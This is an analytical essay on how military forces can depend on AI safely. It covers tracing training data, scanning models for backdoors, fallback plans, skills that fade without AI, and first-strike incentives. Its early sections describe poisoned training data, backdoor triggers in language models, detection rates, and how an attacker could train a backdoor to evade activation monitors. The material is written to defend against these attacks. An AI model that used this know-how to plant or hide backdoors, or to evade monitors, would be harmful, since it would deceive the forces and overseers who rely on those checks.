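A record of origin lists who took each picture and when, who labelled it, and what happened to it afterwards. It should include a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. If a labelling company later turns out to be compromised, engineers can remove the pictures it labelled and retrain the model. Engineers cannot use the record to find labels that were wrong from the start, so it makes sense for a second company to label a sample of the same pictures.

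A digital signature lets a unit check that a model file is the one its maker approved. This would catch a swapped download or an altered update. But if the maker unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature will still be valid. The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's answers. Arif and colleagues found that their attack still worked when only the model and its software were signed, but that also signing the wrapper and settings would block it.

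An inventory of model components extends the software inventory to the base model, training datasets, compression tools, wrapper and settings. Without one, staff may not know that a drone's detector and a headquarters' image search were built from the same downloaded model, so if they found a fault in one, they would not know to check the other.

Automatic screening of training data is much weaker. Boisvert and colleagues ran their directly poisoned records through four commercial and open-source safety filters, and none caught more than 8%. The filter with the best score on tool records also flagged 52% of the harmless ones. One filter caught 69% of the web records that contained visible hidden instructions, with no false alarms, but the records it missed would still have been enough for a working attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in an isolated area until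 software and people have checked it. This slows delivery, which is a problem when a unit needs a model retrained within days, for example for snow.

### Searching for the trigger

Engineers can also examine the finished model. One approach looks for statistical oddities in the model's numerical weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that could cause it. IARPA's programme measured both by the chance that a detector would rate a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best trigger inversion methods scored 0.93 and 0.96 on two sets of models that detect objects in images, but the only score reported for a set of models that monitor network traffic was 0.71.

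*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. It then picks out recurring strings, places the most suspicious ones in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

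| Method | What it checked | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Language models trained to repeat a fixed phrase | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Language models trained to write insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported separately |
| *Watch the Weights*, tested by Boisvert and colleagues | Tasks given to a compromised agent | 100% | 97 to 100% of harmless tasks |

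Microsoft's result is impressive, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. A scanner also tends to do best on the kind of backdoor it was designed to find. A method called BAIT had a perfect score on IARPA's language models, but it found between 43% and 92% of backdoors when Microsoft's researchers, who were promoting a rival method, ran it on three families of their own models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor whose trigger was a meaning (an obsession with a fictional series) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. The test didn't use the scanner's special prompt, so it may understate what the full scanner could do.

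Other methods watch the model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites detection scores above 0.99 on specially built models, but warns that an attacker who knows the method could train a backdoor to evade it. Checks for tampering can also raise false alarms. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner tested on three tampered and five clean models flagged clean ones as suspicious. If a force rejected every flagged model, it might soon run out of models to use.

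### Why a clean result proves little

Nobody can test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to test them all. The trigger might also be a longer phrase, a topic or a date.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but the buyer can't know by how much, because that depends on the kind of trigger the attacker chose. Suppose one in 100 available models has a backdoor. If a scan catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases, the chance that a model with a clean result is compromised falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker has chosen a kind of trigger that the scan catches only 10% of the time, the chance is still 0.9%.

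A force can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger by giving the same picture to two detectors built independently by different companies and sending any disagreement to an analyst. If a backdoor makes one detector miss a launcher, the other will usually find it. Ordinary mistakes also cause disagreements. If each detector is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 95 of every 1,000 pictures, which is nearly eight hours of checking at five minutes each. Running two models also takes twice the computing. The method fails if both companies started from the same compromised base model or bought pictures from the same compromised supplier, and the inventory can help identify these shared sources.

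If a force finds a backdoor, it may be unable to repair the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because current methods weaken the backdoor but cannot guarantee that nothing remains. It is safer to return to a version from before the tampering and retrain it on data of known origin. This is possible only if the force kept the old version and can tell when the tampering began.

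## How do commanders plan for the loss of AI?

A force that finds a backdoor in its main detection model may have no clean version to restore, and its staff must then find targets some other way while the fighting continues. A drone strike on a data centre or a dispute with a supplier would leave them in much the same position. Because planners cannot write a separate plan for every cause, they do better to identify which tasks would stop without AI and decide who would do them and how.

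### From a list of tasks to a fallback

The staff begin by listing every task that uses AI and how long the force can manage without it. A division might last an hour without finding enemy rocket launchers, a day without ammunition forecasts and a month without help in drafting reports. Under U.S. Army (2021) guidance on keeping headquarters running in an emergency, planners should coordinate such priorities with the people who run the computer systems. Without that coordination, a technician may restore the report-writing tool before the one that finds rocket launchers.

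The staff then write down what each task needs (power, computers, links, data, suppliers, trained people) and look for anything that more than one task depends on. Some overlaps are easy to miss. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* (2026) reports that NATO's supreme headquarters and America's global commands now run the same Maven software, and that NATO is starting to connect its members' versions. If a headquarters plans to ask an ally's headquarters for help, a flaw in the platform could stop both at the same time.

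For each shared need, the staff judge how it could fail, how long a repair would take and whether anyone would notice the failure. Repair time usually matters more than cause. A crashed server may take an hour to restore whether a hacker or a bad update caused the crash, while a withdrawn model can take half a year to replace. Next the staff choose a fallback, write down the signal for switching to it, and name the people and supplies it needs. Then they rehearse it and fix whatever didn't work.

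### A PACE plan for target analysis

A PACE plan lists four methods for doing one task, in order of preference. The example below is for a division headquarters that uses a distant AI system to find targets in drone video. All the numbers are invented.

| Method | People | Targets checked in a day | Power | Signal for switching to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: AI system in a distant data centre | 20 | 200 | Main generator | Normal working |
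| Alternate: smaller model on a local server | 20 | 80 | Second generator, parked 200 metres away | Two failed connection checks in a row |
| Contingency: analysts watch the video and mark a map on laptops | 50 | 30 | Vehicle engines | Local server down for 30 minutes, or too many wrong answers |
| Emergency: paper map, voice radio and runners | 50 | 10 | Spare batteries | No working screens |

Output falls from 200 targets a day to ten, so the plan has to state which ten. The obvious choice is the ones that could hit the division soonest. The contingency needs 30 more people, and if they come from the planning staff, planning will slow down. If the main model starts giving wrong answers, the alternate helps only if its model is really different. If the alternate uses a smaller, compressed copy of the main model, the analysts should go straight to watching the video themselves.

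In *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, Bradley and Almanza publish the plan that the US Army's III Armored Corps uses to send digital fire missions. The corps tries its secure network first, then radios that can relay through satellites or each other, then high-frequency radio, and last vehicle-mounted command software that can choose among several links. They warn that such plans can list backups that units can't use, as when a corps names a new radio as its alternate while its divisions are still waiting for theirs.

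### Four methods, one generator

The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the constant hum of generators in a battlegroup headquarters. Suppose a division headquarters plugs everything into one generator, and it stops at two in the morning. The satellite terminal and the local server, its primary and alternate systems, shut down together. The laptops last perhaps four hours. The radio batteries last until evening but can't be recharged. By the second night, the staff have only runners, torches and the last map printed before the power failed.

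As with data centres, a shared cause of failure greatly increases downtime. If each of the four methods fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four are down together for less than an hour a year. If one generator powers all four and is down 2% of the time, the headquarters loses all of them for about a week a year. The plan in the table avoids this with a second generator and vehicle engines, but these may all get their fuel from the same truck, so the staff also have to trace the fuel supply for each power source.

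A shared network does the same damage. In early 2024, III Armored Corps went to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert to command a division in a large exercise. Part of the corps' network failed as the corps tried to link up with the division, leaving it without voice, data or backup communications for four days. Bradley and Almanza conclude that communication methods that all run on one network should not be counted as separate. Their article also promotes a contractor that supplies the technicians they recommend, but officers are unlikely to invent a failure that embarrasses their own corps.

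### Deciding when to switch

The signal to switch to a backup must be clear enough for a tired watch officer to recognise without debate. The most detailed public example is Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), which accompanies a short story about an American division in Lithuania. The division checks its main network, including Maven, every 15 minutes. It switches to another communication method after two missed checks in a row, after losing more than half its data for ten minutes, or when an alarm warns of false satellite navigation signals. Under the first rule, the division would switch 15 to 30 minutes after a link fails.

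Switching to a fallback system for every brief fault wastes time. Suppose a unit loses 40 minutes of work by changing over and back, and the fallback is as good as the main system. A unit that always switched immediately would lose 40 minutes to a five-minute fault, while one that never switched could lose a day to a long one. If nobody knows how long the fault will last, a sensible rule is to wait 40 minutes and then switch. The unit then never loses more than twice what it would have lost had it known the fault's length in advance. A longer wait makes sense if the fallback is worse than the main system, but a unit may need to switch immediately if an attack is approaching.

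Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, considers step-by-step plans obsolete. In Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026), he calls them "useless against concurrent multi-band jamming" because the enemy can block several methods at once and target any transmission it detects. He wants software that splits each message and sends the pieces by several routes at once.

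That should help with communications, though every route then also depends on the routing software. It helps less with target analysis, where the fallbacks are different ways of working. Twenty analysts cannot run the AI at full speed and also do the whole job by hand, but they can keep the local server running and update the paper map every hour, so that a switch takes minutes.

### When the answers are wrong

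A system can pass every connection check and still give wrong information. In 2013 the American minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a Philippine reef that its digital chart misplaced by about eight nautical miles, and the Navy had to break up the ship where it lay. Mark Hagerott, a former naval officer, writes in Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that investigators criticised the crew for relying on satellite positions and digital charts instead of checking by eye.

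A useful check on an AI system must not share the system's faults. Two screens that show the same model's output will always agree, even when the model is wrong. More independent checks include an analyst who watches the original video, a radar, and a patrol that inspects the wreck afterwards.

The staff also need a rule for when to stop trusting the AI, agreed before anyone is under pressure to keep using it. Suppose 5% of the AI's flags are normally wrong, and an analyst checks 20 flagged objects against the video each shift. The table shows how different limits on the number of errors would work if the error rate then jumped to 30%.

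| Errors in 20 that end trust | False alarms at the normal error rate | Chance of catching the jump in one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 shift in 13 | 96% |
| 4 | 1 shift in 63 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 shift in 390 | 76% |

With three shifts a day, a limit of four errors means one needless switch every three weeks, which doubles as a rehearsal. (The analyst should also check pictures in which the AI found nothing, for the reasons that apply in fog and snow.)

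Checking a sample of the system's answers will not catch an enemy who changes one answer at the decisive moment. Some single events should therefore be enough for a unit to stop relying on the system, such as a friendly unit being labelled hostile or a model file no longer matching its signature. The fictional division has a similar rule: if shells land in unexpected places or map positions drift by more than 100 metres, it stops exchanging targeting data with allies and returns to voice and paper until it has reviewed what happened.

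Only the division's commander or executive officer can order that step, which seems too strict, given that anyone on a firing range may call a ceasefire. A watch officer should be able to suspend the AI immediately. Restoring it should require a test and a more senior officer's signature. While the AI is suspended, the staff have to recheck every target they have approved since the last clean sample.

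### Choosing a plan that needs AI less

A commander can also limit the damage by choosing a different operation. Suppose plan A yields 100 units of output with AI and 20 without it, and plan B yields 80 with it and 60 without. If *p* is the chance of losing the AI, the average outputs are

Plan A: 100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*

Plan B: 80 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p* = 80 − 20*p*

The two are equal when 60*p* = 20, so when the chance of loss is one third.

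| Chance of losing the AI | Plan A, average | Plan B, average | Plan A's chance of reaching 50 units | Plan B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 78 | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 84 | 76 | 80% | 100% |
| 33% | 73 | 73 | 67% | 100% |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 50% | 100% |

A commander who puts the chance of losing AI at 10% should choose plan A if only the average result matters. But a division fights a particular battle only once, so the choice also depends on what that battle requires. If the division needs 50 units to hold a bridge, it has a 10% chance of losing the bridge under plan A and none under plan B. If it needs 90, only plan A can work, and the commander has to accept the 10% risk.

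The chance of losing the AI also depends on the enemy. Disabling it reduces plan A's result by 80 units and plan B's by 20, so an enemy who knows which plan is under way gains four times as much by disabling it under plan A. Few commanders could tell a 10% chance of loss from a 40% chance. If the chance rises from 10% to 40%, plan A's average result falls from 92 to 68, while plan B's falls only from 78 to 72.

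If rehearsal raises plan A's output without AI from 20 to 40, the break-even chance of losing AI rises from a third to a half, so the commander can rely on AI in more situations.

### How much faster is a staff with AI?

The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments. Companies built planning tools in about two weeks and compared them with people. Each plan matched targets with aircraft, weapons and supporting forces.

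| Experiment | People alone | AI | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Not given | Planning seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute | 97% workable with the best tool |

The figures for the first two experiments come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). It quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that some DASH 2 plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to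 over 90%.

At a 70% success rate, three in every ten plans are bad, and somebody has to find them. If an officer spends two minutes checking each plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three themselves. Only someone who can write a plan is likely to notice that it uses the wrong sensor for the weather.

The DASH 3 results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best AI tool (97%) with typical human performance (48%), which favors the AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover such a complex scenario, so the people probably did worse than they would have on familiar problems. Even so, the gap is large, and a staff that lost such a tool might produce worse plans as well as take longer to make them.

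How much the delay matters depends on the rest of the operation. If aircraft need an hour to reach the target, cutting 16 minutes of planning to a few seconds reduces the total from 76 minutes to about 60. AI can save more time on staff paperwork. In the NATO wargame that Forces News describes, Captain Justin Cobb got a six-page warning order from an AI tool in 45 seconds and estimated that it had saved him two days on formatting and wording alone. A headquarters that lost the tool would have to do those two days of work itself, possibly in the middle of a battle.

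### Skills that fade

The people in these experiments had presumably learned to plan by hand. Staff who lose their AI after years of using it may do worse. The closest evidence comes from medicine, in a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced an AI tool that points out precancerous growths during a colonoscopy but did not use it for every patient. In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool.

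The study was not randomised, so the later patients may have been healthier. The clinics were also much busier in the second period, and tired doctors miss more. But if even half of the drop came from lost habits of attention, those habits faded within months in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The cautious plan, plan B, suffers most when staff get out of practice at working without AI. If this reduces its yield without AI to 40 units, the break-even chance of losing AI rises from a third to a half. The commander still gives up 20 units if the AI works, but gets much less protection if it fails.

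Staff who still have the skill may stop using it. In a 2024 experiment, also outside combat, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but the pattern suggests that a half-day introductory course may teach staff just enough to make them trust the system too much.

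Researchers know little about how AI affects decision-making in military staffs. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders build intuition through practice and that AI gradually takes that practice away. This is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment to support it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning exercises for several years, but still calls its true effect on decision-making "unexplored".

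The obvious remedy is for staff to work regularly without AI. If plan A's staff did one shift in ten by hand, their average output would fall from 100 to 92. In peacetime that loss hardly matters, because the output is mostly practice anyway. Bradley and Almanza want units to train on their fallback communications every Tuesday, as routinely as they service their vehicles on Mondays.

### Who decides when the links fail?

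A brigade that cannot see the division's map or reach its commander needs authority to act as well as tools. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security takes it "as a given" that communications will fail in places.

American, British and NATO doctrine all rely on mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, but leaves the method to them, so that a unit on its own can keep acting sensibly. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) treats it as a subordinate's duty to use initiative within the commander's intent. British forces call a fallback a "reversionary mode".

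People still make the decision. A 2012 Pentagon directive required makers of drones with semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that a drone that loses contact attacks only targets an operator has already selected. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI require that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to a rule for withdrawing trust, but the principles set no threshold for doing so.

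Planning for the loss of AI is harder for NATO because its members keep national control over some decisions. Bradley and Almanza report that the allies have no standard PACE (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency) process for when their shared network fails. They fall back on liaison officers, who are slow and few. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, urges the alliance to agree on response triggers and delegate authority before a crisis, so that commanders do not have to wait for decisions that cannot reach them.

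Ukraine has formally adopted NATO-style command, but its officers have often complained that senior commanders still control small units closely. Its troops communicate more flexibly, mixing military radios with phone networks and mobile apps and switching to whatever works that day, though Bradley and Almanza note that bandwidth and jamming often limit these tools.

Delegated authority needs limits on targets, area and time. An order might let a brigade that has been cut off for 30 minutes approve strikes on rocket launchers in its own area for the next 12 hours, if two sensors confirm each target. Strikes near a hospital would still have to wait. Modern War Institute's *The Division Arrives Light*, the fictional story behind the PACE card, describes how delegation can go wrong. A Polish officer fires on his own authority, and the round falls short among American cavalry. Any force that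 lets more people open fire with less information should expect some real friendly-fire incidents.

### Has anyone practised without AI?

No army appears to have published results from an exercise in which it switched off a staff's AI partway through. The four-day communications outage in the Mojave was an accident, and it tested the loss of a network rather than the loss of AI. When the US Army deliberately cut a rocket artillery company off from its headquarters, the company kept its own software. The Starlink failure of July 2025 was a harder test, but nobody has published how many targets Ukrainian crews missed because of it.

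Recent experiments mostly test what AI adds. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 DASH experiment that compared crews with and without new tools. It gives no speed or accuracy figures and mentions no trial in which a crew lost its tools mid-problem. Limited time is probably one reason experiments seldom test the loss of AI. A two-week event meant to improve software leaves little time to switch it off, and a unit that gets one large exercise a year does not want to spend it performing badly without its tools.

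A proper test of how staffs cope when AI fails would be simple to design. Two equally experienced staffs would fight the same scenario, one with AI and one that had never had it. On the second day, the organisers would take the AI away without warning and measure how long the first staff needed to produce a workable plan and how many targets it missed compared with the second. In another run, they would leave the AI on, shift a tenth of its map positions by 300 metres, and time how long the staff took to notice. Kunertova recommends something similar for NATO, with ambiguous data and tampered inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without slowing to a halt. Such testing is becoming urgent because NATO's version of Maven reached full operational capability in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

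### How deeply should a force depend on AI?

Kunertova argues for going ahead with military AI. In her view, it brings no new kind of vulnerability, because hackers, jammers and power cuts predate it. In the future she considers most plausible, disciplined cyber security and resilient power keep the risk manageable. Much of the evidence supports her view, including the short grid outages, the easily fixed generator faults and Ukraine's move of its servers abroad.

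Refusing AI is also risky. Maven cuts the staff needed for targeting roughly a hundredfold, and a force without such a system might lose to an enemy that had one.

Part of her evidence is outdated. The experts she consulted ranked computing power as the least vulnerable part of military AI, below data, algorithms and people. Her report appeared four weeks after Iranian drones knocked out cloud computing in two Gulf states, but the experts had presumably given their opinions before the attacks.

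Hagerott argues that digitisation has weakened the ability to recover. A flaw in shared software can reach every unit on the same day, whereas a traitor in one cockpit endangers only one aircraft. Failures can also go unnoticed because fewer people know how the equipment should behave. He wants the Pentagon to slow the spread of AI into jobs where it displaces human skill, keep old stand-alone equipment in service longer, and retain crude backups like the one his shipmates called the "Get-Home Box", which steered the ship with simple electrical signals if the electronics failed. The US Naval Academy has already gone back to teaching navigation by the stars.

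His weakest claim is that people are nearly impervious to cyberattack. Attackers deceive people all the time, and Kunertova's experts rated humans the most vulnerable part of the system. His remedy is also expensive. If Maven really lets 20 analysts do the work of 2,000, a force that kept 100 analysts trained to work by hand would manage only 5% of that work. Better maps and cameras would narrow the gap but not close it.

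The disagreement is mostly about how long an outage lasts and whether anyone notices it. Good security and spare generators deal with short, obvious failures. They do little about a model that takes six months to replace, a data centre that never comes back, or a map that is wrong by 300 metres. Those failures require people who can still do the job without AI, which is a reason to decide task by task how much to depend on it. A headquarters can depend on AI for drafting orders, because losing it means two days of typing. A ship under missile attack may have to depend on it, because no crew could react fast enough by hand. People can still confirm that a shape on a screen is a launcher and not a school bus, and mistakes in that task are irreversible, so a force should pay to keep the skill even though it will rarely need it.

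## Does dependence on AI encourage a first strike?

A force that fights much worse without its AI gives an enemy a reason to attack the AI first. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. In a 2019 article she argued that a new military technology can make conflict more likely when armed forces depend on it heavily and enemies can exploit its weak points. Centralised systems and reliance on data could give digital technology this effect.

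### From strength to temptation

CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) makes an earlier version of the argument, using the example of the radar for the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The missile had an advertised 50% chance of destroying its target with the old analogue radar, and a digital upgrade raised this to between 72% and 99%. The new radar also accepts targets from headquarters and needs less skill to operate.

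The force then comes to depend on the upgrade. Crews no longer learn to read a raw radar screen, and commanders plan around the higher hit rate. But hackers could enter through the network connection, which the old radar lacked, and a crew that knows only the digital display may not notice a deception. In 2007 Israeli aircraft crossed Syria and its air defences did not react, perhaps because a cyberattack had shut them down.

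Both sides now have a reason to act early. The weaker side can't win while its opponent's network works, so it wants to disable the network first. The stronger side knows this and may attack the weapons that threaten its network before the weaker side can use them. CNAS compares the problem to Japan's dependence on imported oil, which contributed to its decision to attack Pearl Harbor after an American embargo.

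In 2016, few if any forces depended completely on digital systems. CNAS considered a force most stable if it used digital systems but could still fight without them. An Army targeting cell in which 20 people do the work of 2,000 is much closer to dependence.

### What the strike has to achieve

The argument that dependence on AI encourages a first strike holds only if the strike would work, its effect would last, and the victim would fight badly without the system. War must also seem likely, because a state that strikes first gives up any chance of peace.

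Suppose a weaker state has 60 units of fighting strength, a stronger one has 100 with its AI and 40 without it, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. The weaker state then wins an ordinary war 37.5% of the time. If it disables the AI for the whole war, it wins 60% of the time. Let victory be worth 100 to it, defeat 0 and peace 90. If *w* is the chance of war when it waits, striking first pays only if

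60 > 90 × (1 − *w*) + 37.5 × *w*

which requires *w* to be above 57%. The table weakens the conditions one after another.

| First strike on the AI | Weaker state's chance of winning | Striking pays if the chance of war is above |
|---|---|---|
| Always works, lasts all war, victim falls to 40 units | 60% | 57% |
| Works half the time | 49% | 79% |
| Works half the time, and victim falls only to 80 | 40% | 95% |
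| The same, but lasts a tenth of the war | 38% | 99.5% |

The numbers are invented, but a good fallback and quick repair clearly remove most of the incentive to strike first. The last row assumes that every day of the war matters equally. An attacker that can time a short outage to cover a landing or a raid may gain much more than that row shows.

Real attacks have met these conditions unevenly. Hackers disabled Viasat's modems in 2022, but Ukraine's army reportedly relied mainly on other links. RUSI judged that Iran would have had low confidence that its strikes on Gulf data centres would weaken enemy forces. Later research disputes CNAS's assumption that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace.

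A cyberattack's effect may also be brief. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, expects hackers who cut the power or cooling at an intelligence centre would rarely disable it for long, because it should have backups. The attackers would gain most if their own forces were ready to strike before it recovered. Bombs can do more lasting damage, as Amazon's Bahrain region shows, but the attacker cannot easily deny dropping them.

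### What players did with a cyberweapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first round, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

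The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Both conditions applied to the third group and neither to the fourth.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first round | Used nuclear weapons, second round |
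|---|---|---|
| It had the cyberweapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides had it | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour had it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side had it | 28% | 0% |

The results support one half of the paradox. Teams with the cyberweapon were tempted to use it, and more than 80% did in the second round. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, all but four included a cyberattack. Over 30% of the teams without the weapon planned a cyberattack anyway, which suggests that people overestimate what such weapons can do.

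Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike before they lost control of their weapons, and many players said the weakness made them more cautious. But some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting local commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if the neighbour had only carried out a successful cyberattack on the command system. Delegation helps a brigade that has lost its communication links, but delegating nuclear launches makes an accidental launch more likely.

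The average group had fewer than 29 teams, so the 21% probably represents about half a dozen teams. The researchers deliberately made the cyberweapon more effective than a real one was likely to be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. The game also tested attacks on nuclear command, not on an AI targeting system. Players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons and might be quicker to launch a conventional first strike.

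Other research is also somewhat reassuring. In *The Information Revolution and International Stability*, Schneider (2018) analysed six years of crisis wargames to learn about American decision-makers. Her 2026 article cites that work as one of several studies in which cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises.

### Chinese plans to paralyse an opponent's system

Chinese military writers describe modern war as a contest between "systems of systems", meaning the sensors, networks, headquarters, weapons and supplies that each side links together. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study of their texts identifies four ways to paralyse an opponent:

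- cut the flow of information
- disable essential functions, such as command and reconnaissance
- destroy the physical sites that hold the network together
- slow the sequence from finding a target to hitting it

An attack on the Maven targeting system could do all four. The Pentagon's reports on China's military describe a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the American system.

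These texts are about how to win a war and don't show that China would start one. China's official policy is to strike only after an enemy has struck. But *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that China's Academy of Military Science published in 2001, says that an enemy who violates a country's sovereignty has already fired the first shot politically, so the country may fire first on the battlefield. A Taiwanese declaration of independence might count as such a violation.

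Chinese authors also worry about their own forces. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles on military AI. They doubted that China had good enough data, sensors and networks, and some warned that an enemy could hack or jam the communications AI needs. If China fixes those shortcomings by connecting more of its forces, it may become more vulnerable to hacking and jamming.

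The United States therefore has a similar reason to attack Chinese networks. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher whom Schneider quotes, argues that each country would have strong incentives to attack command systems that the other uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant only to slow the other country's aircraft and ships could also damage its control over nuclear weapons.

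### Fewer hubs, less to gain

Dispersal makes a first strike less attractive because the attacker has to succeed several times. If a cyberattack on one hub has a 50% chance of working, separate attacks on five hubs have only about a 3% chance of all working. This benefit disappears if the same software flaw gives the attacker access to every hub.

AI can make a network's sensors less valuable targets and its processing centres more valuable ones. Software that combines data from many satellites, aircraft and ground stations can fill in for a few that fail, but all the data goes to a small number of processing centres. Schneider considers these centres particularly dangerous if they also process warnings of nuclear attack, because a strike meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one.

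Separating the nuclear network from the conventional one reduces that danger but lets an attacker know more precisely what it would be hitting. Schneider therefore expects separate networks with a few large hubs to create the strongest incentive for a deliberate first strike. In her analysis, the safest design is a separate network with many small sites and several routes between them, but this design is also the most expensive and least efficient.

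Uncertainty discourages attackers too. They can't fully rehearse a cyberattack on the real network without risking discovery, and a software update may remove their access before they need it. Attacking usually reveals that access, and an intruder who shuts down the enemy's map can no longer read it. The victim also learns that a larger attack may be coming and can put its forces on alert or retaliate. Some wargame teams held back their cyberweapon because they feared nuclear retaliation or wanted to save it for later.

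Uncertainty is less reassuring if the attacker alters data. Schneider thinks attackers are more likely to do this than to destroy a hub, and that it is more dangerous. Staff who find one forged report may come to distrust the whole system, and they have little time to work out what is true if nuclear forces are already on alert. So far, though, people have responded very cautiously to nuclear false alarms, both in wargames and during the Cold War.

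### When the servers are in a neutral country

An army can discourage attacks on its servers by keeping them in a country that isn't fighting, as Ukraine does with parts of its Delta system. But the enemy may decide the servers matter enough to attack anyway, and UNIDIR warns that such strikes could spread a war well beyond the original fighting.

The host government may not know that data centres in its country are supporting a war. Computing work can move between countries when a cloud region fails, as happened after the Gulf strikes. If an army rents servers in country A, and a strike there makes its software restart in neutral country B, the enemy has a military reason to attack B, whose government may never have agreed to host a targeting system. RUSI reports that most governments don't know in detail which data centres even their own critical services use.

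A 1907 Hague convention on neutrality allows a neutral country to leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to armies at war if it treats both sides alike. Lawyers have not settled how far this rule covers running software that chooses targets, which is not quite the same as carrying a message. Host countries can reduce the risk by requiring companies to disclose military work and get permission before bringing it into the country. Companies may resist, since a list of military customers' locations would be very useful to an attacker.

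Even a host that stays out of the war may lose its reputation as a neutral, peaceful place to invest, as RUSI thinks the Gulf states did.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten rivals' AI projects before the AI is ready for use. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state to have it might be able to overpower every rival, so rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait. If each state expects this, each has less reason to race ahead.

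They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate. Under MAIM, states would sabotage first, starting with limited measures such as hacking, and could go as far as missile strikes. They would also discuss which activities they consider intolerable, inspect each other's data centres, and build them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

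MAIM and Schneider's paradox lead to opposite advice about protection. Schneider wants military networks to be hard to disable so that nobody gains by striking first. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, and under it a drastic effort to harden them could be a sign that a state is trying to dominate. These are hard to reconcile if the same data centre trains a future model and runs today's targeting system. A rival could describe an attack on the data centre as sabotage of a project, while the owner would see it as the first strike of a war.

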